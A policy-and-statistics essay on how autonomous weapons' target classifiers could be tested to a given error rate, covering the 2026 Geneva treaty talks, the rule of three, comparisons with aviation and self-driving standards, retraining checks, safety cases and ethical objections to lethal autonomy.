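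The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though one that did not reflect all the progress made. The UN General Assembly had earlier urged the treaty's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

In November, the members met in Geneva and failed to agree on negotiations. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the members instead "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to the conference president, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Jurist reports that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether the result should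 be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and most other participants argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that without clear rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute.

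The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the same preparatory meeting, Russia also said the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Turkey opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument. China and Britain welcomed the report and called for a new mandate that could win broad agreement.

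The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the November result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate.

Even a binding text might leave reliability to each state's judgement, since "adequately" could mean one error in 100 or one in a million. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and the December draft makes the exchange of review practices voluntary. Outsiders would then have little chance to check a claim that a weapon had passed its tests.

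### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target with an unknown probability p, and testers show it n civilian vehicles without getting a single error. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper limit on p after such a clean run comes from the same formula as the earlier bound for answers without a mistake:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

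n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It converts a required error rate directly into a number of trials:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |

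The 95% is a property of the test and is not the probability that a particular weapon meets the standard. A classifier whose true error rate is exactly one in 10,000 would pass a test of 30,000 trials about 5% of the time. If 20 suppliers each submitted such a classifier, at least one would probably pass.

A good classifier can also fail the test. One that errs once in 100,000 cases, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. Testers can plan a longer test that permits an error or two. Allowing one error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and allowing two raises it to 6.3, so the test would need 47,000 or 63,000 trials. Testers have to choose the length in advance, because a tester who keeps extending the test until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

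If engineers repair the classifier after an error, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different model. Testers also need separate trials for missed targets. A classifier that never reported a target would pass any test that used only civilian vehicles.

A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high for a system that examines many objects. If 50 drones each look at 1,000 civilian vehicles an hour, together they will report about five false targets an hour. Where real targets are rare, most alarms could be false even at this rate.

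### How aviation and car makers handle the same problem

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that classifiers fail far too often by the standards of safety-critical engineering, even on familiar data, and that their performance on unfamiliar data falls gradually, sometimes about as fast as people's does. Lohn therefore disputes both parts of the common description of AI as "brittle", which is that it works well within certain limits and breaks outside them.

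Several industries grade equipment by how often it may fail. The table combines Lohn's figures with the rule of three:

| Standard | Loosest graded level | Strictest level | Clean running needed to prove the strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Cars | 1 in a million hours | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
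| Industrial equipment that is rarely used | 1 in 10 uses | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |

In 2020, the top answer from the best ImageNet classifiers was right in just under 90% of cases, which met only the loosest level in the last row. The reference network in VanillaBench, from 2026, scores 93.6% and would also meet only that level. A system in continuous use needs far higher accuracy. At ten images a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and Lohn calculates that it would need to be 99.999997% accurate to reach even the loosest aviation level.

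That comparison is harsh, as Lohn partly concedes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a system that combines many frames before acting can tolerate an error in one of them. But a shadow or decoy can cause the same error in every frame, and then combining frames doesn't help.

No one proves that software meets the strictest aviation level by counting failures, because the 3 billion hours of testing required is about 340,000 years. Lohn notes that the aircraft software standard includes a warning against quantifying software errors the way engineers quantify hardware failures. Certifiers rely heavily on checking how engineers specified, wrote and tested the program. This works less well for a neural network. In ordinary automatic braking software, a designer decides how the car will respond to each radar reading, and a reviewer can inspect that decision. A network's responses come from training,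 so the reviewer has no equivalent line of code to inspect.

Lohn's examples also show that a strict standard for aircraft may not be strict about targeting. Missile launch and the identification of friendly aircraft fall in aviation's two strictest grades, but weapons targeting and anti-missile defence fall in the middle and lower grades, which allow about one failure in 100,000 hours and one in 1,000 hours. The grades mainly reflect the danger to the aircraft and the people aboard. A standard written to protect people on the ground might rank targeting much higher.

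The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but it did so by carrying passengers in a few cities where it had already decided to operate. It also publishes comparisons with human drivers based on more frequent events, such as crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

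Weapons developers could count frequent errors in the same way, such as false targets that a reviewer rejected. These errors would give earlier warning than mistaken strikes, but developers would need evidence that the two error rates rise and fall together. Developers can't accumulate millions of wartime trials the way Waymo accumulated miles, because an army may fire a weapon only a few hundred times before the enemy or the software changes.

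### Rare conditions need their own trials

The rule of three applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 error-free trials took place in dust storms. The upper limit on the error rate is one in 10,000 for the whole mixture, but one in 100 for dust storms, because only 300 trials covered them. If the weapon moves to a front where half the days are dusty, the tests can no longer rule out an overall error rate of about one in 200.

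To show that the error rate in dust is also no higher than one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 error-free trials in dust. Five kinds of weather, six kinds of terrain, four times of day and five viewing angles make 600 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take 18 million trials.

Testers can reduce this number if performance falls gradually between conditions, as Lohn claims, because a trial in light dust is then some evidence about moderate dust. But a gradual fall can still be steep, as Shaya found with radar networks tested only 15° from their training angles, so testers would need closely spaced trials. They also can't interpolate to a condition that nobody has thought of, and with no trials in that condition, the upper limit is 100%.

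The trials must also be independent. A video of one bus yields thousands of frames, but if the classifier recognises the bus in one frame it will probably recognise it in the next. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images in each group, and r measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose testers collect 100 images of each of 300 vehicles, or 30,000 in total, and r is 0.5. The sample is equivalent to about 594 independent trials, so a test with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about one in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if all the images were independent. A supplier's report that gives only the number of images can therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of fifty.

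### New tactics and retrained models

An enemy can change the conditions after the tests have ended. If a new tactic affects a share s of the objects that the classifier examines, and the classifier gets those objects wrong with probability q, then:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ (1 − s) × 3 ÷ n + s × q

Nobody has tested the new tactic, so q could be as high as 1. If a deceptive pattern appears on 1% of civilian vehicles, the limit after 30,000 clean trials rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. More trials of the old kind barely help, because the second term doesn't contain n. An adaptive attacker will look for tactics with a high q and then use them more often, which raises s as well.

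Retraining a classifier also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, even when it improves the classifier. Rainey and colleagues found that radar networks trained on the same data can differ widely in accuracy. An army that updates its model every week would need nearly 4,300 new trials a day to repeat a 30,000-trial test after each update.

There is a cheaper check for small updates. The new model can be wrong only where the old model was wrong or where the two models disagree:

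new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old model passed 30,000 trials, and the two models then give the same answers on 30,000 fresh images from the same conditions. The old model's error rate and the rate at which the models disagree then each have an upper limit of one in 10,000, so the new model's error rate is below two in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. The fresh images need no labels, which saves most of the work. But engineers usually retrain a model so that it will answer differently, for example by recognising striped trucks. They therefore most need labelled tests on the images where the two models disagree.

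This gives a dispute over one word in the Geneva text practical importance. The December draft calls for a new legal review only when a modification has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word made the clause too permissive. An army that updated its software weekly would find a full review each time impractical, but engineers can't know that a change is insignificant until they have tested it. A workable rule might require the agreement check after every update, and a full review whenever the models disagree more often than a preset limit.

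### Narrowing the gap

The number of trials becomes manageable if the army limits where the weapon can do harm. Suppose it declares an operating domain, such as a zone of open sea that civilian ships have been told to avoid. The probability of a wrong strike in each engagement is then:

P(wrong strike) = P(civilian object present) × P(classifier mistakes it for a target)

If the army shows that each factor is below a certain limit, it can multiply the limits. About 3,000 observations without a civilian ship would show that the first factor is below one in 1,000. About 300 clean trials on civilian ships would show that the second is below one in 100. Together, these 3,300 observations would support a limit of one wrong strike in 100,000 engagements, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the classifier alone to that standard would take 300,000 observations.

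The calculation works only if testers measure the second factor on civilian ships like those that would enter. A ship that ignores a warning may have lost power or changed course in a storm, and may look unusual on a sensor. The weapon must also stay inside its domain, which requires a location check that an enemy can't defeat by jamming satellite navigation.

Limits on time and target type help in a similar way. The ICRC wants armies to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the strike. A warship can't change its status like that. This rule was in earlier versions of the Geneva text but not in the July draft.

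In red-team trials, a separate team tries to deceive the system, as an enemy would. Each team counts as one independent trial, however many pictures it produces, because one team can produce thousands of variations on a single idea. If 30 independent teams fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that a similar team would succeed. This limit is much weaker than any in the earlier table, and a real enemy may have more time or a captured copy of the system. Red teams are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that none exist.

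A safety case brings this evidence together and states what each part depends on. For a ship's defences, it might contain the following entries:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian craft rarely enter the firing zone | Traffic records | A new shipping route |
| The classifier rarely mistakes one for a target | Clean trials in the declared conditions | A retrained model or a new sensor |
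| The system stops when it leaves its domain | Tests of its location and weather checks | Jamming that gives it a false position |
| An enemy can't easily create a false target | Red-team trials | A new decoy or a captured system |

The last column matters most after deployment, because the crew uses it to decide when to switch the system off. A safety case can still be wrong if its writers overlooked a danger, so a reviewer with no stake in the project's success should look for dangers missing from the table.

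Before letting a system fire, an army can run it in "shadow mode", in which it selects targets but can't attack them. Investigators can then check its choices without its mistakes killing anyone. Lohn mentions that the US military declares a limited initial capability before full deployment. That practice leaves room for a shadow-mode stage.

Monitoring should continue once the weapon is firing, but a lack of reported errors may only mean that nobody found them. If investigators discover a share d of wrong strikes, then after n strikes with no reported error:

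upper limit on the wrong-strike rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If investigators find no mistakes in 1,000 strikes and would have uncovered any that occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.3%. If they would have uncovered only a fifth of mistakes, the limit is 1.5%. An army that wants to claim a low error rate therefore has to pay for investigations as well as tests. Gathering this evidence would also harm people, because a weapon that errs once in 10,000 strikes would hit an average of three wrong targets during the 30,000 strikes needed to confirm that rate.

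### Missiles at sea and people in towns

Defending a ship against missiles is close to the best case for these methods, and recognising combatants in a town is close to the worst.

| | Missile defence at sea | Recognising people in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of target status | Speed, height and course | Appearance and behaviour, which may not settle it |
| Civilians nearby | Few, and the crew can often track them | Almost everyone in view |
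| Can a target become protected? | Hardly ever | Yes, by surrendering or being wounded |
| Harm from holding fire | The crew may die within seconds | Often a lost opportunity |

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks do not require the special senior-level approval that other autonomous weapons need, provided they target objects and not people.

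Narrow uses can still go wrong. In 2003, a US Patriot battery in the Gulf region shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its older, rules-based system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The system had a limited task, but speed and course, which usually distinguish missiles from aircraft, were not enough to prevent the error. A declared domain therefore has to include friendly and civilian aircraft that behave unexpectedly.

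In a town, nearly everyone the system examines may be a civilian, so restricting where it operates does little to protect civilians, whose safety depends almost entirely on the classifier. Testers also have trouble labelling the test images. A picture of a man with a rifle may show a soldier, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding a shop. If the image doesn't show which he is, a high score means only that the classifier agrees with whoever labelled it. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

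### Would any error rate be low enough?

Some people judge the ethics mainly by results. Ronald Arkin, a US roboticist, has argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't act from fear or anger. His argument supports the standard discussed earlier, that a machine need only make fewer mistakes than people do.

That standard is often easier to test than a fixed error rate. If people hit the wrong target in 4% of strikes and machines in 2%, about 1,100 trials of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it would take about 47,000 trials of each. The comparison therefore needs the fewest trials where people perform badly. Like any other test, it gives limited evidence about new places and tactics.

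Other people object to letting a machine decide to kill, however few errors it makes. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone should consider a person's life before ending it, and a classifier can't do that even when its label is correct. A common reply is that artillery crews often never see the people they kill. But a crew still decides to fire at a particular place and time, while an autonomous weapon may choose whom to attack hours after its launch.

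The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in 2007, that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Under the December draft, responsibility stays with states and individuals and can't pass to machines. That settles who is legally responsible, but not whether the person knew enough to deserve the blame. Testing matters here because a commander who uses a weapon in well-tested conditions can reasonably answer for an estimated risk. Using it in untested conditions exposes other people to a risk that nobody has measured.

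One way to locate the disagreement is to ask whether someone would accept a weapon that everyone knows will misidentify only one person in a billion. If so, their objection is about reliability, and better evidence could in principle answer it, but no test can answer the objection of someone who would still refuse.

The ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit autonomous weapons that respond to the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase that also appears in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Inspectors wouldn't have to agree on an acceptable error rate or find 30,000 trials to show that a weapon meets it. They would have to establish what the weapon is designed to attack, although software that recognises vehicles could later be retrained to recognise people.
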